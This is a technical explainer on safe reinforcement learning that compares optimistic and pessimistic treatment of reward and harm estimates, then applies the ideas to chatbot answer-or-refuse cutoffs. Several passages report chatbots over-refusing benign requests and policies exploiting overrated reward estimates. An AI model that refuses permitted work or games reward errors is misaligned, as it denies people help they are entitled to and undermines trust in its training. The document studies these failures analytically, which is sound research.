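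To choose a policy from the set, the algorithm solves a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and limits are weighted sums of the variables. The variables here are the probabilities of being in each state at each step and taking each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, so a standard solver can find the policy with the highest raised reward. That policy may choose some actions at random. The algorithm runs it for one episode and adds the results to its records.

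As long as the bonuses are at least as large as the true errors, no policy's expected cost is higher than its raised cost, so every policy in the set has an expected cost within the limit. Single episodes can still exceed the limit by chance.

Pessimism about harm may force the algorithm to mix the best permitted policy with the baseline, which earns less. Liu and colleagues make the reward bonus larger than the cost bonus mainly to cover this loss, rather than to account for uncertainty about reward. The bonus is big enough that the chosen policy's raised reward is never lower than the best permitted policy's true reward. The loss is greater when there is less slack, so the formula includes the slack. With H = 10 and a slack of 4, the reward bonus is 11 times the cost bonus.

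### Regret and violation compared

The OptCMDP algorithm, from Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta's *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), is optimistic about both reward and harm. It considers all the environments consistent with the data and follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable one. It needs no safe baseline, but it can break the limit on harm while it learns.

Two later algorithms refine OptPess-LP. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) adds optimism about the transitions by choosing a policy together with the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes both bonuses smaller in a version called DOPE+. The table gives the bounds as Yu and colleagues list them, without constants and logarithms. The zeros in the table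 hold with high probability.

| Algorithm | Uncertain reward | Uncertain harm | Regret over K episodes | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | optimistic | optimistic | H²S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | optimistic | pessimistic | H³S^1.5√(AK) / slack | 0 |
| DOPE | optimistic | pessimistic | H³S√(AK) / slack | 0 |
| DOPE+ | optimistic | pessimistic | H^2.5 S√(AK) / slack | 0 |

All four regret bounds grow with √K, so harm pessimism doesn't change how fast the average loss per episode shrinks, but it does make the loss larger. DOPE's bound is H/slack times OptCMDP's, or 2.5 times as large when H = 10 and the slack is 4.

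DOPE+ improves on DOPE's regret bound by a factor of √H. The earlier analysis assumed that a mistake about transitions could change the future cost by the full H at every step. Yu and colleagues show that the variance of the future cost, added up over an episode, is at most about 2H², rather than the H³ implied by the earlier assumption. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of H^1.5 √(SAK), even without a harm limit. When the slack is a fixed share of H, the regret bound for DOPE+ is within a factor of √S of this lower bound.

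OptCMDP's violation bound counts only the episodes that exceed the limit. Efroni and colleagues also studied Lagrangian algorithms, which adjust a weight on harm as Safe RLHF does, but could bound only their net violation, in which an episode 2 points under the limit cancels one 2 points over. Liu and colleagues use the same net measure for a second algorithm, designed for cases where nobody knows a safe policy. It estimates harm optimistically and tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks over time. Its net violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but it breaks the limit in early episodes.

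Bura and colleagues tested several of these algorithms on a media streaming problem. A device buffers up to 20 packets, and a base station can use a fast service that delivers a packet 90% of the time or a slow one that delivers 10% of the time. The aim is to keep the buffer from emptying while using the fast service for at most 5 of every 10 steps on average. OptCMDP learned fastest but broke the limit by a wide margin. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke it, but OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a steady rate after DOPE's losses began to level off. The researchers attribute this to OptPess-LP's heavy pessimism, which kept it running the baseline for long stretches.

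With 21 buffer levels, 10 steps, 100,000 episodes and 99% confidence, the formulas above give a cost bonus of about 1,100/√n, although the real cost of a step is at most 1. The baseline would have to run for more than 30 million episodes before it passed its own check. DOPE's bonus is much smaller here because it depends on the variance of each transition, so next states that never occur add little to it.

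### Why a small slack makes learning slow

The algorithm can run only the baseline until the baseline's cost bonus shrinks enough to fit within the slack, so a smaller slack makes this phase longer. For DOPE+, this phase has length on the order of H³S²A/slack², so here too, halving the slack quadruples the data needed.

After that, slack determines how often the algorithm can try something new. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline's raised cost is 2 and an untried policy's raised cost is 10. A mixture of the two can use the untried policy in three of every eight episodes. If the baseline's raised cost were 4.9, the mixture could use the untried policy in only about one of every 51 episodes, and the algorithm would collect data about it about 19 times more slowly.

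Zero violation of an average limit therefore still allows running a policy whose true cost is 10, as long as it isn't run too often.

More slack is not always better in practice, because a very cautious baseline usually earns little reward while it runs. Bura and colleagues found modestly lower regret with less conservative baselines.

### The same rule with neural networks

These algorithms keep a separate count for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) applied the rule to neural networks that predict what the robot will see next. Its method, LAMBDA, samples several plausible versions of this predictor, simulates the same policy in each, and takes the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate. On all six simulated robot tasks with camera images as input, LAMBDA ended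 up within the cost limits and outperformed the methods it was compared with. It does not guarantee zero violations during training, but it needs less real experience because much of its trial and error takes place inside the predictor.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also explores optimistically in simulation and adds a check on each real action. The check adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following a known safe policy. If the sum exceeds the budget, the safe policy takes over. With a budget of 5, a robot that has incurred a cost of 3 may not take an action whose estimate is 2.5.

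### Optimism about harm

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which caution about harm prevents a system from finding the safe solution. In a small maze, a short path to the goal usually has a cost of 2, but 20 if a guard is present. A long path always has a cost of 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5, so only the long path is acceptable.

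With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, and a method that limited only the average cost took it in every run. An existing risk-averse method, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), found the long path in 60% of runs, and in 30% when the chance of a guard was 10%. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long path and so exploring it too little.

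Their method, ORAC, trains the same risk-averse policy but collects data with a second one. The second policy shifts each action towards a higher optimistic estimate of reward and a lower optimistic estimate of cost. The cost estimate is the mean of an ensemble minus a multiple of its standard deviation. ORAC found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. On a task of steering a simulated robot to a goal, both methods had to keep the average cost of the worst half of episodes within a limit of 10. Both did, and ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 to WCSAC's 33.8. On a harder button-pressing task, ORAC earned slightly less, 13.9 against 14.2, but its worst-half cost was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC's reward was −1,299 and WCSAC's −1,418, with average costs of 630 and 623 under a limit of 720. All these costs were measured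 on the finished policies, and McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safety during exploration.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, measured the cost of that exploration. Their own method, COX-Q, uses the optimistic cost estimate only to help choose the direction in which to change an action. It then uses the mean estimate to limit the size of the change. If the limit is 10, the mean estimate is 8 and the cost rises by 4 per unit of change, COX-Q changes the action by at most half a unit. When the estimated cost is already over the limit, it also looks for a direction that raises reward and lowers cost.

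The team compared the methods on three simulated driving scenarios: overtaking, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. CAL is an earlier method that estimates harm conservatively but does not explore optimistically. The table gives totals across the three scenarios, with 6,000 test drives per method.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in tests | Test drives that ran out of time |
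|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

ORAC's optimism about harm led to more than twice as many unsafe events in training as either CAL or COX-Q had. Its finished policy was also often too cautious, and ran out of time on 887 of the 2,000 overtaking drives. COX-Q had 16% more unsafe events in training than CAL but 46% fewer collisions after training. Some of that improvement probably comes from COX-Q's better way of learning values, which CAL lacks. The comparison is also limited to one training run per method in each scenario.

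On a set of navigation tasks, the choice of exploration method made little difference. The systems broke the cost limit because they underestimated costs early in training, which Li and colleagues conclude was the main obstacle on these tasks. COX-Q's limit on each change relies on an accurate mean cost estimate, so it gives little protection at that stage. Raising the estimates would address the problem more directly.

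Sometimes the limit itself is uncertain. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a clinical trial of a new drug. Its algorithm estimates the limit from noisy observations, then assumes a value either stricter or looser than the estimate. Over T episodes, both versions' regret and net violation grow with √T. The stricter version should have fewer violations and more regret, but the difference lies in the factors that multiply √T. It can still break the limit because it is pessimistic about the limit but optimistic about how safe its policies are. Zuo and He also suggest using a weighted average of the two values, but their theorems cover only the extremes.

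### Whether a violation can be undone

Liu and colleagues have autonomous cars and power grids in mind, where even a modest number of violations during learning may be unacceptable. Efroni and colleagues accept violations as long as the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, which makes sense if the system can recover from each violation. ORAC and COX-Q learned in simulators, where a crash only causes a reset. Training a real car with ORAC would mean accepting thousands of unsafe events.

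Training a chatbot usually resembles training in the simulator. A cost model scores each trial response before any user sees it, so a dangerous answer does no damage if it stays inside the training system. This removes the main reason to be pessimistic about harm during exploration. Developers still need that pessimism in the policy they release, but they can explore with a different policy, as ORAC does.

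However, optimism helps only if a trial gives new information about the true reward or harm. Scoring a response with a finished reward model gives none, so the offline argument for pessimism applies.

People provide new information when they label new responses, as they did between the three rounds of Safe RLHF. At that point a developer can be optimistic about both scores and send annotators the responses that might be very helpful or might be less harmful than they look. If a response turns out to be dangerous, only the annotators see it. Their labels could also correct overestimates of harm that would otherwise cause over-refusal.

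A chatbot that learns from live conversations is like the Mars rover because its trials have real consequences. If its safe baseline is to refuse everything, its refusals don't show how harmful its answers would have been, so the first evidence would have to come from occasionally answering real users.

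## Pessimism on both sides at once

When a system learns from a fixed dataset, it can misestimate both the reward and the harm of an unfamiliar action. Suppose a set of recorded drives contains few sharp overtaking manoeuvres, none involving a crash. A learned reward function may extrapolate that faster is always better, while a learned cost function has no basis for predicting a collision. If the designer lowers only the reward estimate, the system may still choose the manoeuvre because speed is rewarded and the harm remains understated. Raising only the harm estimate leaves overrated rewards uncorrected, so the system may choose an action like the exploiting answer in the earlier four-candidate example.

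*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) tests one algorithm, the Constrained Decision Transformer, on simulated robots and cars, once with the true rewards and costs and once with estimates learned from comparisons and safety labels. With the learned estimates, average cost rose in all three groups of tasks, from 1.24 to 1.50 times the limit, from 1.00 to 1.71 and from 0.60 to 1.28. Average reward fell in two groups and rose slightly in the third. These results give an idea of the combined effect of errors about reward and errors about harm, but the experiment does not separate the two.

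### FASP

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents FASP, a method that adjusts both the reward and harm estimates. FASP first labels a recorded step unsafe if a violation occurs within about the next 14 steps. It then trains a generative network on the records to produce new state-action pairs, and a classifier picks out the unsafe ones. To get unfamiliar pairs, FASP gives the network cost levels outside the recorded range and keeps the outputs that the network reconstructs poorly.

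The two critics, which estimate long-run reward and cost, learn from the data in the usual way but with an extra requirement each:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[Q_C(s,a)] \ge \varepsilon_C \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[Q_R(s,a)] \le \varepsilon_R$$

The averages cover the unsafe and unfamiliar pairs. Tao and colleagues add the reward requirement because a raised cost may not stop the policy from choosing an unsafe action with a very high reward. They prove that a large enough multiplier on the cost requirement would raise the cost estimate of every generated pair above ε_C. In training, however, the multiplier grows only until the average cost estimate reaches ε_C, so individual pairs can keep a low estimate.

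FASP is only partly an example of double pessimism. Its thresholds do not depend on how uncertain each estimate is, and it also lowers the reward of actions known from the data to be unsafe. The reward of such an action may be well known, and lowering it counts the harm twice, because FASP also raises the action's cost.

Tao and colleagues tested FASP on nine tasks from DSRL, a collection of recorded data for safe offline learning. Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are roughly the worst and best in the data, and a cost of 1 is the limit. FISOR, a competing method, steers the system toward states from which it can avoid all future violations.

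| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASP | 0.72 | 0.08 | 9 |
| FISOR | 0.48 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Imitation of safe records | 0.56 | 0.81 | 7 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.74 | 1.11 | 5 |
| Constraints Penalized Q-Learning | 0.16 | 2.70 | 5 |
| COptiDICE | 0.50 | 4.20 | 3 |

On seven of the nine tasks, FASP had the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit.

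The team also varied how many steps ahead the method looks. With one step, costs on three tasks were between 2.4 and 4.5. With 14 steps, all three were below 0.5. With 32 steps, the costs almost vanished, but the reward on one task fell to zero. When the task was to drive a car in a circle, looking six steps ahead was enough to keep the cost within the limit, at 0.89, and earned a reward of 1.00. Looking 14 steps ahead earned 0.67, a third less, because the method was more cautious than the limit required.

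### Constraints Penalized Q-Learning

An older method uses a single judgement about familiarity for both adjustments. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, push the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions up towards 1.5 times the limit. The reward critic then learns from the target

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_C(s',a') \le \text{limit}\}\; Q_R(s',a')\big]$$

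where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. An action over the limit therefore contributes no future reward, whether the data show it to be harmful or merely lack it. Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, which makes zero the most pessimistic value possible. If rewards could be negative, the same rule would make a forbidden action look better than a permitted one with a negative value.

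Xu and colleagues first tried the more obvious method, subtracting λ times the raised cost from the reward, but it did not work well. They call the cost critic "distorted" because the raised values spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data. Comparing the cost with a limit uses less of this distorted information than subtracting it does. FASP also subtracts its raised costs, but with good results on its own benchmark, and no experiment explains why subtraction worked better there.

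On three simulated walking and running tasks, with half the data from a policy that broke the limit, Constraints Penalized Q-Learning earned more reward within the limit than methods that also had to stay close to the data. In one of those methods, the multipliers for cost and closeness alternately grew until they outweighed the reward. The familiarity detector sometimes mistook familiar actions for unfamiliar ones, which pushed costs further below the limit than necessary.

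Later results were much worse. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the method on 26 DSRL tasks with stricter cost limits. It exceeded the limit on 14, and on the other 12 its scaled reward was zero or negative, no better than the worst run in the data. This could happen if the familiarity detector misses dangerous actions on some tasks and rejects nearly all actions on others, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

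### Errors that survive double pessimism

Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, trains two critics for reward and two for hazard, meaning the worst future violation. It uses the lower reward estimate and the higher hazard estimate. At each step it generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with an estimated hazard above zero, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. FOCAL kept the average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks.

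The hazard estimates were still often wrong. On a task with a simulated drone, FOCAL classed its action as safe at 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation and as unsafe at 32.4% of the steps that no violation followed. On two other tasks, the rates of missed hazards were 12.5% and 22.1%, and the rates of false alarms were 21.9% and 31.2%. Some of these errors reflect what the policy did later in the episode. Even so, taking the higher of two estimates evidently does not make every error an overestimate, and the same system can have both missed hazards and needless caution.

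Some exploitation of the reward estimates may also remain. Keswani and colleagues varied the number of candidates on five tasks, and on all five the true reward was lower with 64 candidates than with 16. Selection for errors in the estimates would produce this pattern, but the drops were small, between 0.02 and 0.06.

These results don't show how much each adjustment contributes. Tao and colleagues varied the look-ahead and the amount of data, and Keswani and colleagues varied the policy's training objective, the filtering of training data and the way FOCAL samples actions, but neither team switched off the reward adjustment or the cost adjustment alone. Xu and colleagues' failed first attempt comes closest to a test of harm pessimism alone, but they give no figures for it, and their final method also changed the policy update.

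Cleaner comparisons exist, but each covers only one side. Lee and colleagues compare two versions of COptiDICE for harm, and Coste and colleagues compare ensemble rules for reward. The literature lacks an experiment that tests all four combinations on the same tasks: no pessimism, pessimism about reward only, pessimism about harm only, and both.

### Separate bounds in SACPO

For language models, the most explicit treatment of both errors is theoretical. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, analyse a method called SACPO, which trains a model for helpfulness and then trains the result again for safety. They write g for a safety score, which is harm with the sign reversed, and show that with high probability

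$$|r - \hat r| \le \alpha\, U_R \qquad\qquad |g - \hat g| \le \alpha\, U_G$$

for every response. U_R and U_G measure how poorly the helpfulness data and the safety data cover a response's features, much as in adversarial policy optimization, and α depends on the desired confidence. The proof assumes that both true scores are linear functions of the same features. The two errors then enter the guarantees through the sum

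$$\Gamma = \alpha\,(U_R + \lambda U_G) + |\lambda - \hat\lambda|\,B$$

where λ is the ideal weight on safety, λ̂ is the weight actually used and B limits the size of the scores.

If the policy's estimated average safety meets the requirement, its true average falls short by at most the average of αU_G · exp(2Γ/β) over the ideal policy's responses. This bound is zero when there is no uncertainty about safety, however bad the reward estimates are. Otherwise, greater uncertainty about reward makes the bound larger. At β = 0.1, adding 0.1 to αU_R for every response multiplies the bound by exp(2), or about 7.4. This is a reason to care about errors in both estimates even if only harm matters, but a weak one, because a looser bound does not mean that more harm occurs.

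SACPO itself is not pessimistic, because it never calculates U_R or U_G. It trains on helpfulness data and then on safety data, using standard methods such as direct preference optimization. A variant called P-SACPO deliberately sets the weight on safety too high, then averages the resulting model's parameters with those of the helpfulness-only model. This changes the weight on safety by the same factor for every response, regardless of uncertainty. With GPT-4 as the judge, SACPO models beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but this is not evidence for or against pessimism.

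### Counting the same doubt twice

Adding the two uncertainties is reasonable in a worst-case bound. As a penalty on each response, the sum can be far too large. Suppose the designer ranks responses by a net score r − λc with a fixed λ, and applies both adjustments with the same k. The adjusted score is

$$(\hat r - k\sigma_r) - \lambda(\hat c + k\sigma_c) = (\hat r - \lambda \hat c) - k\,(\sigma_r + \lambda\sigma_c)$$

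The ranking depends only on the net score, so the relevant uncertainty is the standard deviation of the net error. If e_r and e_c are the errors in the two estimates and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of e_r − λe_c gives

$$\sigma_{\text{net}} = \sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_c^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_c}$$

The square of σ_r + λσ_c has the same first two terms, and its third term is +2λσ_rσ_c. Since ρ is at least −1, the sum of the separate penalties is never smaller than the net uncertainty. When both estimates are uncertain, the two are equal only at ρ = −1.

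If σ_r = 3, λσ_c = 4 and k = 1, the separate penalties add up to 7 whatever the correlation between the errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the net uncertainty is √(9 + 16) = 5. For example, a response might contain a joke that may not amuse the user and mention a chemical that may be hazardous, where resolving one uncertainty doesn't help resolve the other.

With ρ = 1, the two scores are too high together or too low together, so the errors mostly cancel and the net uncertainty is only 1. This could happen if the models misestimate how detailed a set of instructions is, since detail raises both scores. Suppose such an answer has a net score of 6 and a refusal has a net score of 0 with almost no uncertainty. A penalty of 1 on the net score leaves the answer at 5, well above the refusal. The separate penalties would instead reduce the answer's score from 6 to −1, so the system would refuse.

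With ρ = −1, the net uncertainty is the full 7, because harm is underestimated whenever reward is overestimated. Medical advice with a wrong dose might be like this, because a model that misses the mistake overrates the answer's helpfulness and underrates its harm. The overtaking manoeuvre is similar, and separate penalties are exactly right here.

Selection can produce the same combination even when the errors are unrelated. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and ρ is 0. The one with the highest net score has a net error of about 12.5 on average, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of 5. About 4.5 points come from overrated reward and 8 from underrated harm, in proportion to the variances of 9 and 16. The selected candidate therefore tends to have both errors that double pessimism is meant to correct, but the penalty that matches its net error is still a multiple of 5, not of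 7, the sum of the two separate standard deviations.

The designer could choose a smaller k if the correlation and the ratio of the two uncertainties were the same for every response, but both probably vary. A k small enough for the instructions would then be too small for the medical advice.

An ensemble can measure the net uncertainty directly if each member scores both reward and harm. The designer calculates r − λc for each member and takes the standard deviation of the results, without estimating ρ. This does not work if the reward models and cost models were trained independently, because they are then paired arbitrarily and their errors will look uncorrelated even if they are not. Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates. With five members and uncorrelated errors, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.5. In the example, the net uncertainty would be 3.6 at ρ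 = 0.5 and 6.1 at ρ = −0.5.

The objection no longer holds when harm has its own limit, because a response that exceeds the limit still exceeds it even if it is more helpful than estimated. The margin kσ_c is then the right kind of allowance, regardless of the correlation.

### One reward model for both

Training one model on overall judgements seems to avoid the double counting, because the spread of predictions across an ensemble of such models directly reflects uncertainty about the net score. However, the designer can no longer set λ or a harm limit, and the scores may also get worse.

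Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on a dataset of human comparisons. Some learned only from comparisons about helpfulness, some only from comparisons about harmlessness, and the rest from both. Each model was then tested on picking the best of several responses. On tasks about harm, the models trained on both were right 61% of the time on average, and the harmlessness models about 71%. On tasks about helpfulness, the models trained on both were right about 50% of the time, and the helpfulness models about 51%.

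The difference is clearer on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording:

| Training data | Correct when the model should prefer an answer | Correct when it should prefer a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91% | 12% |
| Harmlessness only | 6% | 99% |
| Both | 64% | 86% |

The mixed models were much more balanced than either specialist, but they ranked an unnecessary refusal higher in 36% of the first group and a harmful answer higher in 14% of the second. Their scores were also closer to zero, even when they ranked the responses correctly. With such narrow margins, a modest penalty for disagreement could reverse a correct ranking.

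Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the cause inside the models. They identified the neurons most active on each type of data and found an overlap of about 50% between the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with 30% by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harm tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the mixed models. Activity from the two models tended to push the results in opposite directions on harm tasks, but there was little sign of conflict on helpfulness tasks.

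This suggests that the two objectives interfere when one small model learns both. The main experiments do not compare the mixed models with a weighted sum of the two specialists' scores, so they do not show that separate models would rank responses better overall. The overlap is also weak evidence that errors about reward and harm may be related, since one misread feature could affect both, but it does not determine the sign of ρ.

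Gong and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels using human feedback on simulated driving. A policy trained on overall preferences drove safely in 77% of tests. Their method, PreSA, learns a policy directly from separate preference and safety labels. That policy drove safely in 85% of tests, but there were so few test drives that the difference could be due to chance. The version of Safe RLHF that first learned separate reward and cost models from the feedback produced safe driving in only 63%. Collecting separate labels may therefore help even when optimizing two learned scores does not.

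## Neutral estimates with unequal weights for harm and benefit

Pessimism changes a system's estimates of reward and harm. A designer who thinks harm matters more than helpfulness can instead keep both estimates as accurate as possible and give harm a heavier weight. On this view, how likely a harm is and how bad it is are separate questions, and caution should affect only the judgment of how bad it is.

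*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) argues for this separation and criticises US agencies for basing cancer regulation on upper-bound estimates of risk. It compares two reading programmes, one that works better for poor students and one for average students. Someone who cares most about poor students should place a higher value on their progress, not exaggerate how much the first programme helps them.

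### The answer-or-refuse cutoff

Suppose a chatbot can only answer a request or refuse it, and the request is harmful with probability p. Answering yields a benefit B if the request is benign and a loss H if it is harmful. Refusing yields zero. Answering is better when its expected value is positive:

$$(1-p)B - pH > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a benign answer is good, then H = 9B and the cutoff is 0.10.

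Uncertainty about p itself makes no difference to this rule. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.14, with an average of 0.08. The expected value of answering is 0.92B − 0.08 × 9B = 0.2B, the same as if the designer knew that p was 0.08. A designer who adds a margin of 0.06 to the average uses 0.14 instead, refuses, and gives up 0.2B on average.

The rule needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about one in ten requests with an estimate of 0.10 should be harmful. A model's raw scores are seldom calibrated. *RISA* (2026), which tests a method for correcting refusals, found that a higher refusal threshold could slightly reduce over-refusal but also reduce safety on harmful prompts. It also found that each model needed its own calibrated threshold.

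### Counting the same concern twice

With H = 9B, a margin of 0.06 lowers the effective cutoff from 0.10 to 0.04. Setting H = 24B with no margin gives the same cutoff, since 1/(1 + 24) = 0.04. The table shows the same margin's effect at other weights.

| Chosen harm weight | Cutoff | Cutoff with a margin of 0.06 | Equivalent harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 6.1B |
| 9B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 24B |
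| 15B | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 399B |
| 19B | 0.05 | below zero | refuses everything |

If the designer chose 9B because harmful answers are much worse than unhelpful ones, the weight already accounts for this difference. Adding a margin for the same reason counts it twice, and the system behaves as if someone had decided that harm was 24 times as important. This distortion grows with the original weight.

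Statistical tests can contain a hidden weight in the same way. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, notes that the usual 5% test for approving a drug minimizes the worst-case loss if wrongly approving a drug is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. That calculation treats all mistakes of one type as equally bad. If bigger mistakes count for more, and the regulator minimizes the worst-case regret, the same test implies a factor of 102, though few people who use it have chosen either number.

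Margins that depend on uncertainty can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a chemistry question has an estimate of 0.05 and a margin of 0.06, and a finance question has an estimate of 0.09 and a margin of 0.005. With a cutoff of 0.10, the chatbot refuses the chemistry question and answers the finance question, which is nearly twice as likely to be harmful. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe the same problem with two chemicals, one twice as dangerous as the other. If regulators overestimate the risk of the more dangerous chemical by a factor of two and that of the other by a factor of ten, they will restrict the safer one.

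Margins also multiply when an estimate has several stages. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high. Something similar could happen in a chatbot if separate teams built its input filter, cost model and output filter, and each team added its own margin.

Adding a margin to correct a known error is not double counting. If the estimates are 0.06 too low on average, adding 0.06 removes that bias, and the weight on harm can stay at 9B.

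### The cost of refusing a benign request

Refusing can also do damage. A person who needs medical information might delay treatment, for example. Let R be the cost of refusing a benign request. Refusing now has an expected value of −(1 − p)R, so answering is better when

$$(1-p)B - pH > -(1-p)R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B+R}{B+R+H}$$

With H = 9B and R = B, the cutoff rises from 0.10 to 0.18. With R = 5B, it is 0.40. A margin of 0.06 is also less drastic when refusals count as a loss. At R = B, it is equivalent to raising H from 9B to about 14B.

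The same comparison can test whether a more cautious model is worth having. If a share π of requests is harmful, extra refusals are worthwhile when

$$\frac{H}{B+R} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{increase in refusals of benign requests}}{\text{reduction in harmful answers}}$$

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an irrelevant image to borderline requests raised three models' refusals of benign requests by 51, 34 and 23 percentage points, and reduced their harmful answers by 18, 5 and 6 points. If 10% of borderline requests were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be at least 26 to 61 times as bad as a false refusal to justify the change, depending on the model. If 1% were harmful, it would have to be about 280 to 670 times as bad. These ratios ignore differences in severity and the possibility that users would find the same information elsewhere.

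### Harm-averse utility

The cutoff treats H as the badness of an outcome, but people often care about whether an action caused the outcome. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, but the second kills some who would have lived without it.

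Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, here giving no treatment. The harm of an action is how much worse off it leaves a person than the default would have, and its benefit is how much better off. The first treatment has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm. The second has a benefit of 0.4, but also a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived. In general,

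$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{action}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{default}] = \text{expected benefit} - \text{expected harm}$$

A system that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to harm in this sense, because it will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. To make it harm-averse, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

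For the chatbot, with refusal as the default and R = 0, this weighting changes the cutoff to B/(B + (1 + λ)H). If H = 9B, then λ = 5/3 gives a cutoff of 0.04, the same cutoff that a margin of 0.06 produces. But if the default is to answer, refusing a benign request counts as the harm, and the cutoff becomes (1 + λ)B/((1 + λ)B + H), or about 0.23. The default therefore determines whether the same aversion to harm makes the chatbot much more cautious or much less.

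Aversion to harm also differs from aversion to uncertainty. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice, a user who expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the $10 trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return, and if it is averse enough, it makes the trade.

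An action is needlessly harmful if some alternative does less harm and has at least as much expected utility. Richens and colleagues prove that a harm-averse objective never favours such an action. Under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and their outcomes, including a learned reward, will favour one after some change in the environment, even if the system retrains. This is a serious limitation of putting harm weights into a reward model. But a harm-averse objective requires a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, which developers rarely have.

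### Objections to counterfactual harm

Weighing harm relative to a default can lead to strange choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider switching from a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7, where the two outcomes are independent. Switching prevents a death with probability 6/42 and causes one with probability 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a death prevented, the expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so a person following this rule would keep the deadlier gun. A developer following the same rule could reject an update that harms fewer users because it harms different users.

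*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that comparisons of this kind can also form a cycle. In its hypothetical tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that such preferences are consistent if they cover everything that could have happened to a person, not only what did. They also argue that the roulette result can be reasonable in other settings. For example, a judge might reject cash bail that slightly reduces crime overall if it causes some people to reoffend who otherwise would not have.

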